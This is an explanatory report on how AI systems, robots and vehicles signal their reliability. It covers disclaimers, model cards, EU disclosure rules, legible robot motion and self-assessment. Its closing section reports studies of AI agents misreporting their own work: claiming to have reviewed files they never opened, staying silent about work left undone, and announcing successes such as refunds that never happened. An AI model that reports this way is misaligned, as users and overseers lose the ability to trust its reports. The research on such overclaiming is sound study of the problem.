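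Calibration did not visibly improve over the 15 cases, most likely because participants never saw the true diagnoses. They could see that a melanoma score of 98 came with a reliability score of 11, but not whether the prediction was wrong. Participants in Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating experiment did see whether predictions were correct, and their reliance changed accordingly. The skin-lesion result does not establish that no learning occurred, because the statistical models of calibration over time did not give usable estimates. Someone who checks moles with an app at home has the same problem as the participants, because they may not learn the diagnosis for weeks, if ever.

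### Standing disclaimers

General disclaimers tell most people what they already know, that AI can make mistakes. In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). They found that 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never does. Participants also highlighted the phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices. Likes outnumbered dislikes by 1.5 to 1 for "AI can make mistakes" and by 4 to 1 for "Verify the results". Kelley and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, therefore advise developers to avoid vague, repeated warnings and give practical advice on checking, though they accept that new users may need more reminders.

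How much people like a warning is a poor measure of how useful it is. Participants also liked phrases about AI constantly improving, and the paper recommends telling users about such improvements, but this could reassure users without helping them avoid errors. More usefully, participants wanted to know how often AI is wrong, which kinds of question it handles more reliably, and how to check an answer quickly.

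Advice to check also works only if people follow it. Of 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% reported checking at least sometimes. People tend to overreport checking, as Kim and colleagues found when they compared reported use of sources with clicks. About 11% mentioned checking when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, but this won't catch a plausible error. A few checked at first but stopped because the answers kept turning out well.

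People may also stop noticing a warning they see every day, which psychologists call habituation. There is little direct evidence of this for AI disclaimers. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, collected 378 ratings from 52 people who read short passages about finance, medicine and AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one at the end in small type or bold, or in a banner at the top. Placement had no significant effect on how much people thought the disclaimer had influenced them. Todkar interprets the weak response to banners on the AI passages as "banner blindness", but the survey did not track attention or show people the same warning over weeks of use. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.26 for the banner, so the question can't have measured the warning's effect very well.

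One participant in that survey became more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. That fits the higher trust in the skin-lesion study, but a single comment is weak evidence.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots can also put a disclaimer in the answer itself, but they have largely stopped doing so for medical questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from several companies 500 common patient questions, three times each, and counted explicit statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. Such statements appeared in 26.3% of answers from the only 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12.4% from 2023 models and 0.97% from 2025 models. Advice to see a doctor didn't count, so answers without a disclaimer may still have urged caution. The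 researchers used the programming interface, so the counts also exclude any notice that a chat app displays around the answer.

The reported share of AI responses to medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash attached disclaimers to 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images. The other three models from 2025 had almost none, so a simple average over all four is about 10%. Disclaimers on medical images did become much rarer, but probably not as rare as 1.05%.

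The disclaimers were also unevenly distributed. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer can do immediate harm. With images, models added disclaimers more often when the picture showed signs of serious disease. Users could not rely on the disclaimers to decide which answers to check, because they varied with the topic or the apparent severity of the illness, which are not the same as the chance of an error.

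The image models that diagnosed more accurately gave fewer disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues think the decline is dangerous because people may take a fluent answer for a doctor's opinion, though better models may need fewer warnings. They want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting the disclaimer matters more than including one every time, since identical wording on every answer would have the same problem as a standing notice.

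A company may also want a disclaimer it can cite if something goes wrong. Tesla may have the same motive for warning buyers that they must supervise its driver-assistance system. Uniform wording without practical advice suits this purpose, and a notice may protect its maker even if nobody reads it. The decline in medical disclaimers complicates this explanation, because a company concerned only with liability would have had good reason to keep them. Developers may have decided that their terms of use protected them enough, or that the warnings annoyed users. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of the decline, because the companies don't publish the relevant design decisions.

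### From model cards to a map of errors

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents that describe a model's intended uses, its test results for different groups and conditions, and its known limits. The companies behind the leading chatbots now publish system cards with major releases. These cover benchmarks and safety tests, and some include how often a model falsely claims to have finished a task. Some are more than a hundred pages long. They help developers choose a model and researchers compare models, but few people will read one before asking a chatbot a health question.

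A card that breaks down results by type of task can improve the resolution of readers' trust, but they still have to work out which category their own question belongs to. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, had software do this for them:

1. They trained a model to predict from personal details whether a Californian earned more than $80,000. It was right 80% of the time on new cases.
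2. They marked each training case by whether the model had got it right, and trained a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, to predict those marks.
3. Each branch ended in a group of similar people. For each new case, the researchers found the matching group and showed the share of its members that the model had judged correctly, for example 82.5%.

The tree predicted whether the model would be right with only 66% accuracy. In the experiment, 272 people judged 40 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI was wrong on eight cases. The researchers chose four where the displayed figures were below 80%, which was a useful warning, and four where they were above 80%, which was misleading.

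The last three columns of the table compare people's odds of following the AI with those of people who saw only its prediction. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

| What people saw | Correct decisions | AI right | AI wrong, low figure | AI wrong, high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
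| Prediction and the model's confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The overall accuracy figure made people somewhat more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, although the increases on wrong predictions may be due to chance. Figures for the individual case helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones, except when the figures were misleading, in which case they did real harm. The tree seemed to do less harm than the confidence score. Behzad and colleagues conclude that the tree led to slightly better-calibrated trust, but the difference was not significant, and the confidence score led to slightly more correct decisions.

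A decision tree's main advantage is that it can show why a model is likely to err, for instance because the model often misjudges people in a particular age group and occupation. Participants never saw those reasons because the researchers worried that the full 517-node tree would overwhelm them. The experiment therefore tested a second kind of confidence score, and it is still unknown whether knowing the reasons would help.

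### Disclosure duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will soon require providers of high-risk systems to make some disclosures about accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, providers must supply instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, capabilities and limitations, and level of accuracy. The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy, which is more useful than an average accuracy figure alone.

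These duties were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement (National Law Review, 2026), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*).

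Article 50 covers a wider range of systems, including ordinary chatbots, and has applied since 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists its four duties:

- Providers must inform people that they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect.
- Organizations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorization must inform the people exposed to it.
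- Organizations must disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a general reference hidden in the terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough. Seyfarth's *European Commission Press Release* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

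None of the four duties in Article 50 concerns accuracy. A chatbot's maker must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, but doesn't have to tell them how often the machine is wrong. Article 13 requires instructions that cover accuracy, but these are for deployers, meaning those who use a system professionally. A clinic that buys a high-risk skin-cancer detector will be entitled to its accuracy figures from August 2028. Someone who photographs a mole at home is not a deployer, so they would have to depend on medical device law or the maker's goodwill for the same information.

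## How robots and vehicles show intention and inability

Someone who works beside a robot arm or waits to cross in front of a driverless car has probably never read its instructions, and may have only seconds to work out what it will do next by watching it. A machine's movements, lights and displays can show its goal, and some can also show that the machine is unable to reach that goal.

People consider both a robot's ability and its intention when they decide whether to leave a task to it. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, had 400 people choose between letting a drone pick its own destination and giving up points to steer it themselves. The drones differed in ability and in how much risk they took. The more capable ones always succeeded in clear weather and 66% of the time in a thunderstorm, while the less capable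 ones succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain. After five rounds of searching for targets, participants faced the same choice for mapping and firefighting, without seeing the results. Their decisions depended on what they thought the drone could do and was trying to achieve, and their overall trust was not enough to explain them. Participants who believed that another person was choosing the destinations reported more trust but did not always hand over control more often.

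### Predictable and legible motion

A robot's motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it early and confidently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, illustrate the difference with handwriting. Friends would expect a hasty scrawl in someone's diary, but they may struggle to read it.

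Their model assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently. Every path has a cost, which in their main example is half the squared speed, added up over the whole movement. A steady reach in a straight line has the lowest cost, so it is the most predictable:

predictability = exp(−cost)

The model then estimates which goal an observer would infer. If all goals seem equally likely at first, the probability of each one depends on how far the movement has reduced the cost of getting there:

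P(goal | motion so far) = exp(V_start − V_now) / Σ exp(V_start − V_now)

V is the cost of the cheapest route to that goal, from the starting point or from the current position, and the sum runs over all the goals. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement, weighted by time:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | motion up to t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. This gives the most weight to early moments, when an observer most needs help.

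In this example, a robot's hand starts at the edge of a table. Two cups stand 3 units ahead, one 1.5 units to the left and the other 1.5 units to the right, and the hand reaches for the right-hand cup. V is half the squared distance to a cup. Because the cups are equally far ahead, the probability that the right-hand cup is the goal depends only on the hand's sideways position x, and equals 1/(1 + exp(−3x)). The table compares a straight reach with one that swings out beyond the cup and comes back.

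| Share of movement completed | Weight | Straight path: x | Probability of right cup | Exaggerated path: x | Probability of right cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.5 | 82% | 1.2 | 97% |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1.0 | 95% | 1.8 | 99.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 99% | 1.5 | 99% |

Averaged over these four moments, the straight path scores (3 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.82 + 1 × 0.95)/6 = 0.68 for legibility, and the exaggerated path scores 0.74. But the exaggerated path has a cost of 7.3, compared with 5.6 for the straight path, so its predictability score is less than a fifth of the straight path's. The exaggerated path is easier to interpret because it departs from the efficient route in the one direction that would make no sense if the left cup were the goal.

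The example also shows a flaw in the model. The probability of the right cup keeps rising as x increases, so the model rates a wider swing as more legible even if the hand leaves the table. A real observer would start to wonder whether the robot was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore set a maximum cost and look for the most legible path below it. Exaggeration doesn't always help. If a third cup stood between the other two, the most legible path to it would be straight, since a swing to either side would suggest one of its neighbours.

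### Experiments with legible motion

In an online experiment with 432 people, Dragan and Srinivasa showed videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human, each reaching for one of two nearby objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They scored zero if they were wrong, and if they were right, they scored more the earlier they answered. The average score was 6.75 for the legible movements and 5.73 for the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The difference between the legible and predictable movements was significant but small.

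Other participants imagined the movement they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. They rated the straight path as the better match for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to avoid the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. When people's expectations differ like this, a designer can't make the robot predictable to all of them.

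A second experiment, with 320 people, tested how much exaggeration is useful. Legibility rose as the researchers raised the maximum cost to 40, but higher limits did not improve it further. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. They were more confident and more often right at a limit of 40 than with the straight path or at a limit of 320. At 320, they were also more likely to think the robot was heading for neither object.

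A robot's motion is easier to interpret in a video than while working with the robot. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) reports a study in which 18 people prepared tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person gathered the ingredients for that colour. When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. When the cups were far apart, the type of motion made no difference because a straight reach was already clear.

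The time saved did not make the task significantly faster. Some people identified the cup early but then looked back at the robot to make sure, which lost them part of the gain. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion. They also tended to rate it as more predictable than the straight reach, contrary to the theory. When 16 other people judged the same movements online without needing to infer a goal, about 70% said the straight reach was the one they expected. People may therefore call a movement natural because it was easy to work with, which makes such ratings a doubtful measure of predictability.

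The third type of motion in the study came from an ordinary planner that only avoids collisions. It performed worst, but the researchers had deliberately picked its least legible paths. The planner's detours were accidental, yet several people read intentions into them, and one said that the robot had "tricked me".

More recent work applies legibility to other tasks. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) studies robots that meet people in hallways, where the side on which a robot will pass may matter more than its destination. It compares motion that reveals the passing side with motion that reveals the destination. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), 15 people use a game controller to steer a robot arm towards one of two boxes 8 cm apart. The arm helps steer, and its motion is meant to show which box it has inferred the person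 wants. If the inference is wrong, the person can correct the arm before it reaches the box.

### Acting out a failed attempt

A legible reach shows which cup a robot is trying to pick up, but not whether the robot can lift it. If the cup is too heavy, the robot may stop with its hand on the cup, and an observer can't tell whether it is stuck, waiting for permission or out of power. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) presents a way for the robot to show through its movements what it was trying to do and why it failed.

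1. The robot carries out the task until its hand can go no further, for example when it has gripped the cup.
2. A program works out how the hand would have moved next if the task had succeeded. For a lift, that is straight up.
3. The hand stays where it is, while the elbow, shoulder and base copy the missing movement as far as they can. The elbow rises, and the robot looks as if it is straining.
4. The robot returns to the position in step 1 and repeats the attempt twice.

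More obvious methods produced confusing movements. When the program copied the joint angles of a successful lift, the elbow went down. When it copied how each part of the arm would have moved in a successful push, the robot swung to the left.

The program also has to balance the size of a movement against its direction. It scores each body part's movement by multiplying its length by (cos θ)^k, where θ is the angle between that movement and the one the hand should have made. Suppose the elbow can move 5 cm in the right direction or 10 cm at an angle of 60 degrees. With k = 1, both movements score 5. With k = 3, the value Kwon and colleagues used in their experiments with people, the 5 cm movement still scores 5 but the 10 cm movement scores only 1.25.

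In the main experiment, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup or pushing a shelf. Half saw the robot act out an attempt at the task, and the other half saw it repeatedly move its hand to the point of failure and back. Of those who saw the acted-out attempts, 95% ranked the correct goal first, compared with 60% of the other group. They also ranked the correct cause of failure higher, on average about second out of five instead of about third. The method helped most with pushing, because a hand resting against a shelf could mean many things, whereas a hand around a cup already suggests lifting.

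Participants also found the robot that acted out its attempts more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it again, although both robots had failed at the same task. Kwon and colleagues count this as a benefit. Greater trust would help if it led people to give the robot more of the tasks it could do, but the experiment measured only their attitudes. The motion looks the same whether the cup is too heavy or the robot is too weak, so an observer may not know whether to bring a lighter cup or a stronger robot. The motion can't show problems with vision or grip, and the robot has to detect its own failure before it can act it out.

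### Showing the situations that matter most

Acting out a failure explains one problem after it has occurred. A supervisor also needs to know in advance which situations a robot can't handle, and can't learn this from a record of a million miles without an accident. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) proposes showing people how the robot acts in its critical states, the situations where its choice of action matters most.

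The method applies to a robot with a learned policy, the rule that selects an action in each situation. Training can also produce an estimate of how well things will turn out after each possible action. A situation is critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

best value − average value > threshold

Suppose a car can brake, keep its speed or accelerate. On an empty road, their values might be 9, 10 and 10, so the best is only about 0.3 above the average. If the car in front brakes hard, the values might be 8, −40 and −100, so the best is 52 above the average of −44.

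The supervisor checks whether the policy chooses the wrong action in a critical state, treats a harmless situation as critical, or fails to recognize a dangerous one. If a car's critical states include pedestrians on crossings but not pedestrians elsewhere on the road, the supervisor should be ready to take over when someone steps out between crossings.

In an experiment with 72 people, Huang and colleagues used the video game Pong, in which a paddle must hit a ball. People noticed wrong actions in critical states much more readily than missing or false critical states. Wrong actions clearly lowered trust, while the other two errors had no significant effect on it. To notice a missing state, a person has to think of a situation that nobody has shown them. Almost half of the people who saw only correct actions still said they would take over in a critical situation much like the ones the policy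 had just handled.

The second experiment compared two policies for driving on a simulated highway. One crashed about once every 700 time steps, while the other crashed about once every 640 and failed in some simple traffic situations. Sixty people saw either ten critical states from each policy, a minute of each policy's driving, or each policy's actions in random situations. They then looked at pictures of traffic and rated how likely they were to take control. Only those who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one. They also said they trusted the better policy more, but this difference was not significant.

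The same group was less inclined than the others to take over from either policy in critical situations. Critical states therefore helped people tell the policies apart but also made them more willing to rely on both, including the one that failed more.

### A forecast from the robot before it sets off

A robot can also tell users directly how likely it is to succeed. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, recruited 155 people to guide a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. The map was dark except where the robot had been or could see. Craters ended the task, and debris threw the robot off course when it was driving itself. Participants could switch between manual and automatic control or abort the mission at any time.

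On some tasks, a sentence above the map rated the robot's confidence in reaching the goal as very bad, bad, fair, good or very good. For one group, the program based this rating on 100 simulated runs of the task, and for the other it picked a rating at random. Some robots followed their planned route, while others chose a random action half of the time. Participants did not know which kind of rating or robot they had.

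Participants began each task with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 if the task failed, 3 if they aborted it, and 0.1 for every manual move. They therefore had a reason to let the robot drive and to intervene only when it couldn't handle the task alone.

Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none. Aborted missions became more common, which may be because a bad report warned people that the task was hard. Thirty manual moves cost as much as an abort, so giving up could be a sensible response. To measure reliance, Conlon and colleagues used the balance between the robot's moves and the person's:

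control proportion = (robot moves − human moves) / (robot moves + human moves)

The score for how much of the driving the robot does ranges from −1, if the person does all of it, to +1, if the robot does. If the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10, the score is 0.5. People left more of the driving to the robot after good reports than after bad ones, although some still used automatic control after a "very bad" report.

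Their scores on a trust questionnaire changed much less, and were slightly but not significantly higher with informed reports than without. The robot's actual driving had a large effect on the same scores. *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (2022), by the same researchers, reports both increased trust and better performance in an online navigation study. The reports seem to affect people's behavior more reliably than their trust in the robot.

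The random reports came closest to testing how operators respond when a report conflicts with what they see, since a robot might have reported "very good" confidence when facing a field of debris or "very bad" confidence when its path was clear. Conlon and colleagues found that people tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate. Pagliarani and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar result, in which people complied with irreversible or privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it as less reliable. People can therefore act on a clear signal even when they have evidence against it.

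An accurate report can also become outdated if something falls across the route. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, have the robot update its report when its observations are unlikely under its model. They measure surprise by adding up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. Suppose the model gives the robot a 70% chance of being in square A, 20% for B, 8% for C and 2% for D. If the robot finds itself in C, only D was less likely, so the index is 0.02. If that is below the threshold the designer has set, such as 0.05, the robot runs new simulations and sends its supervisor a new report. This takes less computing power than constant reassessment. The new report can also show that the route is easier than expected and the robot needs less supervision.

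### Signals from cars

A human driver can wave a pedestrian across the road, but a driverless car needs another way to signal. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) describes a review by Pascher and colleagues that lists exaggerated paths, gaze, lights, displays and augmented reality as ways for a robot to show where it will move. A car's external display might be a strip of light, a symbol or a short text that tells pedestrians the car will yield.

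The car's braking is also a signal, and it directly affects the pedestrian's safety. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that a robot should make its behaviour clear mainly through its motion, with lights and other cues to settle any remaining doubt. For a car, that would mean braking early and visibly, with the display as confirmation. If the display is used to compensate for late braking, pedestrians have to trust it before they can see the car slowing.

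If a car's display wrongly shows that the car will yield, pedestrians may step in front of it while it is still moving. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres every second, so it will be 14 metres closer if a pedestrian looks at the display for one second before noticing that the car isn't slowing down. Crossing can also be unsafe when the display is accurate. The car may be yielding to one pedestrian while a second, whom its sensors have missed, reads the same message, and the message doesn't apply to traffic in the next lane.

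Conlon's results give some reason to expect that pedestrians would follow a wrong display. Participants followed random reports even though they could watch the robot and lost money when it failed. Pedestrians usually see a particular car only once, so they can't learn how reliable its display is. But people may check more carefully when they risk injury rather than a lost bonus.

A car's display is less likely to mislead pedestrians if it lights up only after the car has started to brake, but the signal then comes later and adds less to what they can already see. A display linked to the car's plan gives earlier notice, but it will be wrong whenever the plan changes. Designers face a milder version of this choice when they make a robot arm's movement show what it is reaching for. If the arm moves clearly toward one cup early on, it is more misleading if it then switches to another.

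Inside the car, an uncertainty display can show the driver how well the system is performing, while a takeover request signals that the driver must resume control. A display that changes gradually gives the driver time to prepare, but only if they look at it. A request is harder to miss, but the system issues it only when a threshold is crossed. Drivers may start to ignore requests if an overly sensitive threshold triggers too many unnecessary ones, while a threshold that isn't sensitive enough triggers them too late. At 120 km/h, a car travels 100 metres in the three seconds a driver might spend looking up, finding the wheel and understanding the road ahead.

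A takeover request also requires the car to detect that it can't handle the situation. A car that kept predicting success, as the maze robot with damaged wheels did, would make no request. This is why the driver must supervise partial driving automation (Level 2) at all times. Even when the system makes no request, it may be unable to handle what comes next.

Pagliarani and colleagues say that drivers of partly automated cars mostly discover the system's limits by watching it fail during their first few drives. The researchers propose "capability onboarding" instead, in which new users experience a machine's limits in structured sessions before they use it unsupervised. These sessions could use critical states as examples. However, Huang's participants judged still pictures without time pressure, so their results don't show whether a driver would remember the right example while driving at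 120 km/h.

### A shared vocabulary of limits

A flashing amber light may mean different things on different robots. In October 2026, Pagliarani and colleagues proposed that robot makers agree on a shared set of signals for capabilities and limits, standardized like traffic signals. They object that approachable robots are currently designed to express warmth and competence but have no common way to express a limit.

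The proposal is part of a wider framework for robots that work near people. The researchers want makers to show that physical risk stays within set limits, that people can anticipate what the robot will do, and that users' expectations match its abilities. They want separate results for each, because a single trustworthiness score could hide a serious weakness. A soft robot, for example, might be safe to touch but hard to predict because its body stores energy and recoils.

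To measure expectations, researchers would ask users to estimate the robot's limits, such as its success rate, the range of its sensors or how much contact force it can safely handle, and compare the answers with tested values:

gap = user's estimate − tested value

A positive gap between a user's estimate and the robot's actual success rate means the user overestimates the robot. If a robot succeeds at 75% of handovers, and five users estimate 95% while five others estimate 55%, the average gap is zero, although every user is wrong by 20 percentage points. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore want separate figures for underestimates and for overestimates, which can lead to an unexpected collision.

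The framework pairs these estimates with records of behaviour, such as how often people intervene, avoid the robot unnecessarily or pull away from it. In a hospital, for example, researchers could compare the force a patient expects from a robot handing over a cup with the force it applies, and record whether the patient flinches. They would repeat the measurements over time, because both the robot's performance and the user's expectations can change. A software update may improve the robot while the user's opinion stays the same, or the robot's parts may wear out while months of uneventful use make the user more confident.

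This is a research agenda, and the researchers have not yet tested whether standard signals would narrow the gap. A useful standard would have to specify the success rate behind each signal as well as its colour. Otherwise, one maker's robot might show an amber light below a 90% chance of success and another's below 50%, and a user who moves between them would misjudge at least one. Someone would also have to test whether each robot meets the standard.

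## When an AI agent reports on its own work

A forecast helps a user decide whether to delegate a task, but after a software agent has worked alone for an hour, its closing report is often all the user reads. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, recounts a case described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 80 files to check and fix. The agent reported that it had finished all 80 and supplied a full write-up, but it had opened only 11.

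### Overclaiming, omission and admission

An agent's record contains every command it ran and everything those commands returned. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) checks agents' final reports against this record. An agent overclaims when it reports work that the record shows it did not do. If it leaves part of a task undone, the paper calls this an omission when the agent neither mentions nor explicitly denies the gap, and an admission when the agent discloses it. The paper counts both overclaims and omissions as misleading.

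Overclaiming is different from factual error. An agent that claims to have read every file but opened only half of them has overclaimed, even if the unopened files contain no bugs. If it opened every file and missed a bug, it made a mistake, but its statement that it opened them all is true. The definition also doesn't require intent to deceive, which would be much harder to establish than which files the agent opened.

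### Five file reviews

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks, and published their results in September 2026. Agents had to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review a cloud infrastructure configuration (100), decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221), check a collection of mathematical proofs (240), and turn a software team's backlog into a work plan (519). All five tasks were feasible, and the files fit within the amount of text each of the eight proprietary models could process at once. The prompts asked the agents to explain the scope of their review and did not pressure them to hide anything.

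Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs. A program checked which files each agent had touched. If an agent had missed any, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and classified the report.

| Model | Runs | All files touched | Admission | Omission | Overclaim | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
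|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
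| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| All | 1,140 | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs were misleading. In more than half of its runs, Grok-4.6 did not mention the files it had left untouched, though it would look honest if only explicit overclaims were counted.

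In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In another, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. That was true, but a reader could easily think it had opened every module, and it had never opened 85 of them. Claude Opus 5 gave a much more useful report in one of its proof reviews. It wrote that it had read 74 proofs line by line and named the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap, so the user knew where to look next.

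The definition of a touched file is lenient. A file counts as touched if any command's output includes one line that appears only in that file, so an agent could touch every file by searching for a common word. Only 19.3% of runs read every distinctive line, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of those lines. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol claimed to have read all 240 proofs after reading 57% of the lines, and the researchers did not count this as an overclaim. More claims would have counted as overclaims under a stricter definition.

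The 366 agents that touched every file could have made at most 366 true claims of full coverage. Another 409 agents made false ones, so at least 53% of all such claims were false. On these tasks, users therefore had little reason to trust an agent's statement that it had read everything.

### Missed defects

The researchers planted one to four defects in each task, such as full card numbers stored in a database or a fraud alarm whose response was switched off.

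| Type of report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| All files touched | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Omission | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Overclaim | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Admission | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that admitted a gap in their work missed the most defects, partly because many of them were reviewing proofs, where errors were hard to spot, but they did warn their users. Agents that overclaimed still missed more than half of the defects, and their users had no reason to look again.

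Agents miss defects mostly because they leave relevant lines unread, and the overclaim itself doesn't cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. But an agent can also give false assurance about a file it has read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, in some reports it restated the faulty step in corrected form and certified that every step was justified. Checking which files the agent opened would not reveal this, because it had read the file.

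These rates may not hold for all agent work. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They also made the tasks large and scattered the evidence across many files, because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaims. The classification seems stable, since eight repeated judgements agreed on 91.1% of the incomplete runs, but they came from one model, which could make the same error each time.

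### Delegation to other agents

Some agents can split a job among subagents, which are copies of the agent that each do one part and report back. In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required six models to delegate in half of the runs and prohibited delegation in the other half. Delegation raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195.

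Among the reviews that stayed incomplete, however, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents do not improve honesty. The two percentages come from different sets of runs, though, because delegation completed many of the reviews that would otherwise have had gaps. The user is still better off, because misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 out of 600. The main agent may pass on a subagent's claim without checking it. Smyth and colleagues say that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 acknowledges this behaviour.

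### False success and hidden obstacles

An action record shows whether an agent did the work but not always whether the work succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' claims with the final state of the system they were supposed to change. For example, an airline's AI agent might tell a customer that it has refunded $686 when the database contains no refund. Advani calls this false success.

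The larger of the two datasets has 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and 36% of those failures, or about 6% of all conversations, were false successes. False successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the system's state independently, which may have kept false claims out of the final message. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain with only 15 false successes.

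In the second dataset, AppWorld, coding agents operate personal apps and record their own result as a success or a failure. Agents recorded success in 75.8% of the failed runs that had a recorded result. That figure excludes agents that never recorded a result and agent designs that always recorded success, and the models included GPT-4o and others from its generation, so it is a poor estimate for current products. It still shows that agents can report failed work as successful without writing any persuasive prose.

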